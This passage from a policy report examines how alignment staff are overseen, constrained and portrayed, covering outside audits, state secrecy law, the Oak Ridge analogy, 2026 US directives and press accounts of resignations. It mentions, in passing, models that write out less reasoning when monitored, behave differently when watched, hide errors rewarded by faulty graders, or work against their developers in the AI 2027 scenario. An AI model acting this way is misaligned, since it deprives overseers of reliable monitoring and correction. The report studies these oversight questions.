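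The attestation rule reasonably aims to prevent published errors that would be unfair to OpenAI. The engineer may not know, for example, that a backup monitor was running. But the rule also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm a fact that might embarrass it. At Anthropic, the engineer could tell METR about the failure as she would tell a colleague, METR could look for it in internal systems, and the company could not veto a finding about the incident.

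### Proposals for frontier AI auditing

The day before Anthropic announced its arrangement, METR proposed minimum conditions for such work. It said developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and should let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its first assessment with METR would be narrower than METR's proposal for alignment assessments.

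Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier examine narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. Tiers let a company try out a new evaluator before giving it more access. But because Anthropic controls what the lowest tier publishes, a favourable report from that tier is weaker evidence than one from METR.

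In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He points out that banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He would still rather have the six than nobody, and wants their number to grow as models become more capable. Six people can probably settle a specific question, such as whether a monitor worked, but they cannot show that a company has no serious problem elsewhere.

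Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, has a more basic objection. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that it is too early to talk of auditing because the science of loss of control is so immature. A financial auditor checks accounts against settled rules, but AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no agreed method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to pass them. If evaluators publish their verdicts without the evidence, other researchers cannot correct them or develop better standards.

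This objection is strongest where the evidence needs interpretation. A competent evaluator can read a grader's code and determine whether it rewarded a model for hiding errors, so the public loses little by not seeing the code. But experts could draw different conclusions from the evidence behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. Companies could reduce the problem by letting several independent evaluators read the full evidence and publish any disagreement.

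Independence also depends on who chooses the evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own, which concerns experts cited by NDTV. An evaluator that hopes to return next year has a reason to be agreeable, and METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that this is true even of an organisation that takes no fees. If a regulator assigned evaluators to companies, a developer could not replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one or quietly withdraw from an assessment when the findings were bad.

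## Secrecy in state-backed programmes

The term "state-backed" covers arrangements in which a government builds AI, pays companies to build it, uses it in secret or tests it. These arrangements differ in who employs the alignment staff and whose secrecy rules they must follow.

### Four kinds of state involvement

In a state-run programme, officials and contractors work under state secrecy law. A company that takes public money normally keeps its own staff and confidentiality rules. If it signs a secret contract with a government, the employees who work on that contract also come under state rules, while their colleagues may not. Public officials at a state testing institute examine models built by outside developers and have to protect those developers' secrets.

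| Arrangement | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme run by the state | The Energy Department's Genesis Mission | AI research at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen |
| Company with state funding | Intel, a chipmaker | Firms that receive money from the Sovereign AI Unit | Zhipu AI |
| Company under secret contract | Eight companies with AI on classified military networks | Google Cloud, for the Ministry of Defence | Suppliers of military systems that use DeepSeek's models |
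| State testing institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | AI Security Institute | China AI Safety and Development Association |

No programme in the top row is publicly known to train models as capable as those of the leading companies. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, mainly applies AI to scientific research. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Energy Department to use it for national security as well, partly through partnerships with companies.

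States fund companies both as investors and as customers. The American government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, but it pays AI developers mainly as a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Zhipu has taken investment from funds owned by several Chinese cities. Such investors may learn more about a company than the public does, but their investment does not by itself make the company's research a state secret.

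CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Chinese association is a network of existing institutes, some of which also develop models, so testers and developers are less clearly separated there than in the United States or Britain.

### How classification differs from company secrecy

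A company decides for itself what is confidential, whereas a government classifies information under published rules. Under Executive Order 13526, issued by President Obama in 2009, American officials mark a document confidential, secret or top secret according to how badly its release could damage national security. The order forbids them to classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, or to prevent embarrassment. Companies face no such general ban when they withhold a failed safety test. Officials can still break the rule, and an outsider who cannot read the document will have trouble proving it.

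A person needs a security clearance to read a classified document. The state grants one after investigating her finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. She must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know, so a top secret clearance does not let her read every top secret document. OpenAI's lists of people cleared for a project follow the same need-to-know principle. But OpenAI can add someone to a list in an afternoon, while a clearance can take months and foreign citizens generally cannot get one. A classified American programme would therefore lose some of the foreign researchers who now do alignment work in American companies.

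A company can dismiss and sue an employee who leaks, but a state can imprison her. The US Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for passing defence information to someone not entitled to it. Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, an official who makes a damaging disclosure faces up to two years, and she cannot argue in her defence that the public needed to know. The Employment Rights Act 1996 would not protect her as a whistleblower, because it excludes disclosures that are themselves crimes. China's law on state secrets, revised in 2024, requires people who handle secrets to get approval before going abroad, and restricts their travel and choice of job for a time after they leave the post.

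American intelligence employees and contractors have a legal channel to Congress that company staff lack. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible and send it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of Congress. An OpenAI employee can write to a senator, but no law requires anyone to forward her complaint.

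The US inspector-general channel suits alignment concerns poorly, because the law excludes differences of opinion on public policy. A report that a contractor had falsified a test would probably qualify, but an inspector might treat a report that the test proved too little as a policy disagreement. Inspectors are also vulnerable to dismissal, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. In Britain, a parliamentary committee oversees the intelligence agencies, but staff have no comparable statutory route for sending it individual complaints. China has no inspectors or legislators who are independent of the Communist Party.

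### Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, shows how a need-to-know rule can create a danger. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The site employed more than 75,000 people at its peak, according to Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman*, and often told them only what their tasks required. Even the chemist William Wilcox worked with uranium that staff referred to only by the codename "Tuballoy", according to the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2005)*.

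The best-known account of the danger comes from Richard Feynman, who was a young physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk he gave some thirty years later, he describes how his senior colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers wheeling around containers of a green uranium solution. Segrè learned that they meant to handle the purified material in the same way.

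The army's officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and reasoned that the plant was safe because it would never hold that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons, the particles that carry a chain reaction from one atom to the next, and that slow neutrons split uranium far more readily. A much smaller quantity dissolved in water could therefore start a chain reaction. The radiation could have killed people nearby, although the uranium would not have exploded like a bomb.

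Los Alamos sent Feynman to inspect the plant, and he found conditions there worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes stacked in one room but had missed another stack on the other side of the wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so the two stacks could act as one.

Officials at Oak Ridge did not want Feynman to explain any of this to the staff. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had foreseen the refusal and given him a reply. *Process Wednesday* (Chemjobber, 2013) quotes the reply as saying that Los Alamos "cannot accept the responsibility for the safety of the Oak Ridge plant" unless the people there fully understood how the process worked. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed. Feynman then told the engineers about neutrons, and they redesigned the storage and handling.

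At Los Alamos, Feynman worked with young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. After he got permission to tell them, they went from solving three problems in nine months to solving nine in three months. They were also gaining experience and improving their methods, which may account for some of the speedup.

Historical work on nuclear secrecy gives some reason to treat Feynman's account with caution. He liked to present secrecy as a set of stupid rules that he outwitted, while other participants remembered it as something that took over their lives or ended their careers. He may also have improved the story of the meeting by having one sentence settle it. But others also remembered workers being kept ignorant. A woman who worked in the Oak Ridge laundry recalled that her job made no sense to her, and rumours spread about the plant's purpose. The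 rules kept the people handling the uranium from knowing the danger, but they failed to exclude the most important rival, the Soviet Union, whose spies learned a great deal about the bomb.

The analogy with AI holds for people who run a model without knowing its faults. Suppose an agency puts a model on a secret network, and its developer knows that the model writes out less of its reasoning when monitored. Operators who don't know this may find a clean monitoring record reassuring. They need to know about the fault but not the model's architecture, just as Oak Ridge's engineers needed to understand neutrons but not how the bomb would work.

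The more important flaw in the Los Alamos analogy is that nobody has comparable knowledge of alignment. Los Alamos had physicists who could calculate how far apart to store boxes of uranium, so the problem was to get that knowledge to the people who needed it. If an AI developer told every operator everything it knew, they still would not know which precautions were enough. Unlike uranium, an AI system might also behave differently when it is watched, and might learn from a document how its handlers check it.

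Feynman's success also depended on Oppenheimer's authority. The army needed Los Alamos, so it had reason to take a threat to withdraw responsibility seriously. An alignment researcher inside an agency could make the same threat effectively only if her approval was required to use the model.

### The American directives of June 2026

The memorandum of June 2026 is the clearest official statement of what the American security agencies want from alignment. It requires the AI they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines steerability as the ability to influence a system's internal workings so that it pursues chosen objectives, which is close to the usual meaning of alignment. Controllability means the ability to monitor and correct a system. OpenAI uses the same word for a different measure, which concerns written reasoning. Agencies must prioritise research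 on all four properties.

Much of the rest is secret or may become so. The memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days and for standard testing methods, "at appropriate classification levels", within 120 days. It provided for publishing those methods only where appropriate. It gave no budget or staff numbers for the research. Nothing public shows how many people in the American security agencies work on alignment, what they have found, or whether any of them can stop an agency from using a model.

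One clause could make alignment work harder. To protect soldiers who rely on a system, it requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change the system without the government's knowledge and approval. This is reasonable, because a supplier should not be able to switch off military software in the middle of a war. But if a developer's alignment staff discover that a model hides its errors, the company may need permission from officials whose missions depend on the model before repairing it.

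*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil liberties group EPIC, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* finds real restraints in the memorandum and in an executive order that Trump signed the same week, including protections against releasing models with undetected flaws. Both assessments can be right, because the restraints are written down but their effect depends on guidance that outsiders may never read.

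The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set up a classified process for measuring how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

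The government shares the results with developers only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that companies may learn little about how officials judged their models and will find a decision hard to challenge. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, but the developer's staff may need the details of a failure to correct it. The process also measures skill at cyberattack, so a model could do badly because it is skilled or do well despite being poorly aligned.

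### AI on classified military networks

On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX (whose AI business includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the companies will deploy their AI for "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which carry secret and more sensitive material. Officials did not disclose the timing, the value of the contracts or which models would come first, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026).

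Anthropic was absent because talks had stalled over limits on surveillance and weapons. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had moved to remove the company from military work, though the NSA and other agencies continued to use it, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The dispute was about what the military may do with a model, not whether the model does what the military intends, but it showed other developers that they could lose military work by insisting on conditions.

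A developer's alignment staff cannot read the logs on a classified network unless they have clearances. When OpenAI announced its agreement with the department in February 2026, it said that safety and alignment researchers with clearances would remain involved. This is one of the few public facts about alignment staff in military work. The public does not know how many researchers have clearances, what they may see, or whether they can tell uncleared colleagues about a fault. If they can't, the company might train its next model with the same fault.

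*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, from Senator Warren's office (July 2026), raised concerns about misuse of the AI tools and about how much Congress and the public would learn of their use. Staff who build the models may know little more than the public about how they are used. IBTimes UK reports that Sofia Liguori cited a classified Pentagon deal among her reasons for resigning from Google DeepMind in London. Google said that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles, but a researcher without clearance cannot check how a customer uses the model in secret.

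### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, deals with alignment more directly. The companies agreed to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An internal team is to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator is to assess them independently, and a board committee is to receive the reports.

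The AI Responsibility Accord is one page long and entirely voluntary, and it suggests only that turning its steps into law may make sense over time (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). It does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). None of its four layers requires a company to show the results to the government or the public, so a company could comply in full while keeping every finding secret.

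Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. It is a task force and will not do AI research, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). Its head, Jay Clayton, is also director of national intelligence. The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and has 120 days to produce a report. At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers to study "model control and accountability", among other subjects, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). It also told the companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

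On 3 December the companies and the task force set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor alignment in critical areas. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but meeting them is weak evidence of quality, since a company could meet the December deadline whether its auditor had access for a week or six months.

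### Britain and China

The British government does the most visible alignment work of any state. Its AI Security Institute employs alignment researchers, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with £15 million for research outside the institute. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state funder, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, which seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. Most of this research is open, but the institute also tests unreleased models and keeps some of its findings confidential to protect the developers. There is no comparable public information about any alignment work at the Ministry of Defence or GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

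State-backed laboratories in China publish safety research too. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI issued a framework for managing severe risks, including loss of control. Reuters reported later that year that Chinese military tenders named DeepSeek's models, but anyone can download those models, so a tender does not show that DeepSeek has a contract. It is not publicly known whether anybody does alignment work in China's military programmes.

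Chinese researchers also face limits on travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or that American officials would detain them. Those who went had to report their plans and, on their return, describe their meetings. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because the company held their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. It is unclear how many alignment researchers the restrictions affect, or whether the authorities treat them differently from people who build models.

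Any such limit keeps Chinese alignment researchers out of the conversations in which unpublished findings spread. It also gives Americans less evidence of how careful their Chinese counterparts are, which makes it easier to assume that they are careless and to hurry in response.

### The argument over a single state project

None of these arrangements combines the leading developers into one project, though such a project often appears in forecasts. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

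Supporters argue that only a state can protect the most dangerous models from other states, because it can vet staff, guard buildings and use its intelligence services against spies. They are probably right about the strongest attackers. But Soviet spies got into the original Manhattan Project, and a single site that held every important secret would be an even better target. A government can also help without taking over, and the June memorandum already directs agencies to offer willing companies threat intelligence, joint testing and help with vetting staff. The need for security therefore supports state protection more than state ownership.

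A single project would end the race between American companies, which now point to each other to justify their haste. Alignment researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also pool findings that their employers do not share. The race with China would remain and might get worse. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project would alarm China and invite countermeasures. A supporter can reply that two governments could agree on a limit more easily than a dozen companies could. But each government would have to verify what the other was doing, and secrecy makes this harder.

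A single authority over safety could halt every large training run in the country and would have no investors to satisfy. Whether it did so would depend on its priorities. The June memorandum orders agencies to supply the most advanced models to security staff "without delay", and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", as Financial Express reports. An authority under pressure to move fast could overrule its alignment staff much as a chief executive can, and there would be no rival laboratory to test its models and publish their faults.

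Opponents worry most that too few people would check the work. Kokotajlo's objection to secret training is stronger here, because criminal law would enforce the secrecy. The government could reply that it would clear several hundred alignment researchers, perhaps more than any one company employs. That would help if they could all read each other's results, but need-to-know rules exist to prevent this. Secrecy can also cut researchers off from useful work abroad. A review in Inference of the historian Alex Wellerstein's work on nuclear secrecy describes an area of secret American research that the government declassified in the 1950s. When American and Russian researchers compared results in Geneva, the Americans had more to learn.

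Less outside scrutiny also weakens the pressure to repair faults. In 2004 the US government restricted public information about nuclear sites. Under these rules it kept secret a leak of highly enriched uranium at a private fuel plant in Tennessee that could have started a deadly chain reaction, according to Physics Today's *Tenn. nuclear fuel problems kept secret* (2007). Grist's *Potentially deadly uranium spill in Tennessee kept secret* adds that more than nine gallons escaped, that a passing employee noticed the liquid in a hallway, and that the company paid no fine. Regulators knew about the leak and asked for a review of the plant's safety culture, but the people who lived nearby could not press for further action.

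Staff could resign from a state project but could not explain why. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb, and security officers made him agree not to tell his colleagues why. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists in Chicago signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. They sent it through official channels, but it did not reach President Truman before the attack on Hiroshima. Robinson and Coxon, by contrast, could tell the public why they had left OpenAI and Anthropic.

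The best reply to this objection is to point to inspectors general and congressional committees, since Rotblat and Szilard had no inspector and no legal right to reach legislators. These bodies would need stronger powers to oversee alignment work. A cleared researcher should be able to report a dangerous model even if nobody has broken a law, and to explain her resignation to the committees in full. Some cleared reviewers should also work for Congress, because reviewers who depend on the project for their clearances and careers would face the same pressures as the staff they check.

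## How public accounts describe alignment staff

Most outsiders never see alignment staff at work. They learn about the work from job advertisements, company posts, news reports, resignation letters, court papers and forecasts, all written by people who want something from the reader. These accounts can still be useful if the reader knows which questions each writer could answer honestly.

### Job advertisements

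Companies advertise jobs to attract applicants, so they have a reason to make the work sound important. They also have reasons to be accurate, since new hires may leave if the job differs from its description, and California law requires all but the smallest employers to state a pay range. Advertisements are therefore good evidence of duties and basic pay. They are much weaker evidence of power, since candidates rarely turn down a job because the advertisement doesn't say who can overrule them.

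OpenAI's job listing *Research Program Manager, Alignment* describes ordinary duties. The manager will run two to four projects at a time, write plans, update trackers, organise meetings and pick up "the operational work nobody else has time to do". OpenAI asks for at least four years in research management, operations, recruiting or similar work, and offers $162,000 to $240,000 a year plus equity.

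The advertisement mentions no reporting line and no power over training or release. The wording suggests that other people decide, since the manager will prepare decision memos and may find herself "chasing a decision". She could still have some influence, because whoever drafts a memo helps choose the options leaders see. OpenAI also wants her to take on important alignment and safety priorities that "don't otherwise have an owner". This is a small admission that nobody is in charge of some of this work, and a company post would be unlikely to include it.

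The person OpenAI hires would have to find out, among other duties, who is working on what in the wider AI safety community and which collaborations are worth pursuing. OpenAI asks for someone comfortable with confidentiality but does not explain what they could tell people outside the company. After the dismissals of October 2026, a careful applicant would want to know that before accepting.

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) advertises a research post paying $350,000 to $500,000. Typical projects include training models to defeat safety techniques, to test how well the techniques hold up, and building tools to evaluate jailbreaks written by a language model. Staff also write scripts and prompts for tests and contribute to papers and talks, according to a copy of Anthropic's advertisement on another site. None of these projects includes approving a model.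 Under the 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide how to act on the evidence researchers produce.

Some jobs give staff practical influence but no formal right to make decisions. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, the team's systems monitor the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. A person who maintains such a system affects what everyone else learns about a model but cannot stop the run alone.

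Senior posts attract more attention and are easier to misread. In December 2025 Sam Altman personally advertised for a new head of preparedness, at a salary of about $550,000. Fortune (2025) quotes his invitation to help the world "gain confidence in the safety of running systems that can self-improve". Under the framework then in force, the new head could advise on a launch, but the chief executive or his delegate decided, though a reader could reasonably assume from the salary and the task that the head could stop one. The advertisement shows what OpenAI wanted when it was posted, but by the following August the company and the Financial Times were disputing whether the team still existed.

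### Company posts and system cards

Employees write company posts and system cards, and colleagues usually review them before publication. The company benefits if these documents reassure customers, regulators and future recruits. They are reliable for formal facts, such as who holds which title and how a test worked. They are most believable when they report unwelcome results that the company had little reason to invent, such as OpenAI's report that Astra had become harder to monitor.

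Public accounts usually leave out the disagreements that came before publication. Readers of a system card don't learn who wanted another month of testing, which results the company considered too uncertain to include, or whether the lead author thought the launch was wise. David Robinson oversaw 12 launch reports at OpenAI before he explained his objections in a magazine.

An accurate post can also mislead by covering only a small part of the story. In February 2026 Joshua Achiam, who had led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, introduced his new job in the company's policy newsletter. *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* gave his previous title, named a new colleague and described his plans to study how AI would change the world, but did not mention that his old team no longer existed.

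### The Mission Alignment team

*OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, published in Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer, reported that the company had disbanded the team in recent weeks and moved its seven employees to other teams. The article does not identify its sources, and Newton discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. That connection gives no good reason to doubt the event itself, since OpenAI described the change as a "routine reorganisation".

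Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead the Mission Alignment team, the same day that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said she was leaving. According to Platformer, the team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) describes the head of Mission Alignment as helping with "defining and evangelizing the mission". Achiam said at the event that he had worked on AI's effects on international security, how charitable foundations might use AI, and new kinds of risk that current safety frameworks may not cover.

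Other outlets described the mission alignment team in words that fit a different team. In *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, Panda (2026) wrote that OpenAI had formed the team to keep its models "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", and counted it as the second core safety unit that the company had disbanded. Almost the same phrase appears in OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*, a job advertisement for a separate technical research team. The most likely explanation is that somebody looked up "alignment" at OpenAI and confused the two teams.

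The confusion continued that summer, when OpenAI divided up its preparedness work. CTech, an Israeli technology site, listed mission alignment as a predecessor of the Preparedness team, although OpenAI had set up Preparedness first.

Headlines that counted Mission Alignment as a lost safety team were mostly wrong if readers took them to mean that OpenAI had closed its alignment research. Months later, the company was still recruiting for that research. It advertised *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) on 29 April and *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) on 12 May, each with a top salary of $445,000. A company that had given up the work would not be advertising these jobs, though the vacancies don't prove that the number of researchers grew, since some may have been to replace people who left.

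The headlines were partly right if safety is understood broadly. Risks that no existing framework covers are easy to neglect, and a small team had been led by someone whose job included thinking about them. Afterwards Achiam had one named colleague, Jason Pruet, a physicist from the US national laboratories. OpenAI gave up some capacity to notice unfamiliar dangers, but how much is hard to judge because nobody has published what the other members worked on.

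In July, *OpenAI权力洗牌* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, cited unnamed Silicon Valley analysts who thought the title of chief futurist was a demotion and that Achiam no longer had a veto over the business. Neither Platformer nor OpenAI described him as ever having a veto. The article also reported, citing posts on X, that he was leaving OpenAI, though later accounts described him as still working there in October.

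### Press reports from unnamed sources

The Mission Alignment story shows why unnamed sources are necessary. OpenAI had no obligation to announce the change, and employees who discuss internal matters under their own names may lose their jobs. A journalist with several sources can establish that a team closed, a memo exists or a meeting took place. The journalist gains readers and a reputation for access, and the sources may gain an advantage in a dispute with a manager.

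Motives are harder to establish from insiders' accounts than events are. A source who attended a meeting knows what people said there but may be guessing why the chief executive refused a request. Sources are also unrepresentative, because staff who think their company behaves well have less reason to talk to a reporter.

Reports also lose detail when other sites repeat them. Tom Cunningham, an economist, quit OpenAI in a dispute over its economic research, which he thought had begun to serve as the company's propaganda. Briefly, an aggregator, ran the story as *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, which sounds like an alignment researcher's warning about a dangerous model. The claim that at least two people had quit over the issue comes from four unnamed sources cited by Wired. The complaint is relevant to alignment, since a company that discourages awkward findings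 in economics might do so elsewhere, but showing that would require evidence about the alignment teams themselves.

### Resignation letters and essays

People who resign publicly can describe, under their own names, events that no outsider saw. They may gain an audience, a new career or peace of mind by doing so. Their accounts can establish what they believed and experienced. They may omit information because it is confidential or because they do not know it, as people in one team often have only a rough idea of what happens in another.

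Mrinank Sharma announced his departure from Anthropic on Monday 9 February 2026, and Zoë Hitzig, by her own account, left OpenAI the same day. The news about Mission Alignment followed within days, so three very different stories about "safety" at AI companies appeared in a single week.

Sharma had been at Anthropic since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since the team was formed in early 2025. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma listed work on the causes of sycophancy, defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and one of the first safety cases, which is a mixture of alignment and misuse prevention. In his letter, he warned that the world was in peril, "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from many connected crises. The letter had four footnotes and ended with a poem, and he planned to take a degree in poetry.

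Sharma's resignation letter named no model, launch or decision that had made him leave. An American Bazaar article, which twice calls him "Shah", concluded that he was hinting at a gap between what Anthropic says publicly about safety and what it does. That reading is possible because he wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he gave no example that would let a reader check it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked the letter and complained that much of it praised Anthropic. That praise fits poorly with the idea that the letter was an exposé.

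Some press accounts also exaggerated job titles. Business Today (2026) called Sharma Anthropic's head of AI safety in a headline, though the article gave his actual position. Elliott, writing for the British radio station LBC, called him an "AI safety boss". Anthropic had at least two other groups doing safety research, Alignment Science and the stress-testing team, as well as a Responsible Scaling Officer. Readers of the headlines could easily think that the person in charge of all this had left.

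Hitzig's essay in The New York Times was much more specific and named the decision she objected to, the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she had spent two years helping to guide safety policies and shape how OpenAI built and priced its models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, she argued that users had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and that selling advertisements on top of such an archive invites manipulation. She did not think advertising wrong in itself.

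Hitzig also proposed alternatives, including one modelled on MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers may use their health data, and elect an ethics board to review the requests. She feared both a free technology that manipulates its users and a better one that only a few can afford. She was clear about what she wanted OpenAI to do, but her central claim was a prediction, and the essay provides no evidence about whether OpenAI's models pursue their developers' intentions.

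The word "Another" in Tangermann's headline, *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*, places Hitzig in a series of departures. This kind of grouping predates 2026. In 2024, PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* treated Jan Leike, Miles Brundage and Rosie Campbell as safety researchers who kept leaving OpenAI. Leike had led alignment research, whereas Brundage and Campbell worked on policy and on how ready the world was for AGI. The article was right that all three were worried about safety, but it could not show that alignment research had lost three people.

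View counts are a poor guide to which departures matter. Fortune (2026) compared three departure posts and found about 1 million views for Sharma's, 6.1 million for Leike's and more than 100 million for Jacob Coxon's. It called Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's and suggested that the public had become more willing to listen. Of the three, Leike had the most direct knowledge of how a company treats an alignment team, since he had run one and had asked for its computing power, while Coxon had worked on pretraining.

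### Court filings and testimony

Lawyers write complaints to win cases, so they choose facts that help their client and state them as strongly as they can. The complaints by Florida and California against OpenAI make specific claims about safety staff, which remain allegations until a court tests them. The exhibits are often more useful than the argument, because the internal messages among them were written before anyone knew there would be a lawsuit.

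Witnesses in court can face punishment for lying, and the other side can question them. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and Altman, Achiam testified about a 2018 meeting, held when Musk wanted to take control of OpenAI's work. According to Leiphone, Achiam asked whether building AGI at Tesla would mean sacrificing safety, and Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues, some of whom later founded Anthropic, gave Achiam a golden donkey with an inscription telling him never to stop being a jackass for safety.

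The story is good evidence that a junior researcher could challenge a powerful founder at OpenAI in 2018, and that his colleagues admired him for it. It also helped OpenAI, his employer, by making the man suing it look careless. The witnesses were answering lawyers' questions, and neither side's lawyers had much reason to ask what an alignment researcher could stop in 2026.

### "AI 2027" and "Situational Awareness"

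Two of the most widely read descriptions of alignment staff are forecasts by former OpenAI employees. Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025.

*AI 2027* is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose alignment staff find strong but inconclusive evidence that its most advanced model is working against them. They ask to stop using the model, and a memo about the evidence leaks to the press. A committee of executives and officials then decides whether to keep using it. In one ending the committee carries on and humanity dies out, and in the other it slows down and brings in outside researchers.

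Aschenbrenner expected the American government to take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers working in a secure location. In his account, people would have to align somewhat weaker systems well enough to hand over to them most of the research on aligning the most capable ones. This makes alignment staff sound like a small elite who supervise AI systems in secret.

*AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* were written to persuade the public and governments to prepare, and Aschenbrenner had also founded an investment firm focused on AGI. The writers' experience makes the forecasts useful evidence of what some insiders expected and feared. *AI 2027* also accurately depicts alignment staff as able to warn but not decide. The testers who flagged GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 were in a similar position, though OpenAI's leaders had an easier choice than those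 in the scenario because they could shelve a product and keep the underlying model.

A story is a poor description of an organisation because it needs a few characters and a moment of decision. The fictional OpenBrain's alignment staff appear mostly as one group with one view, whereas OpenAI spreads the work over several teams whose members disagree with each other in public. Much of what went wrong in July 2026 was also too mundane for a story: faulty graders, a flaw in a package server and alarms that nobody had built yet.

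### Headcounts of safety staff

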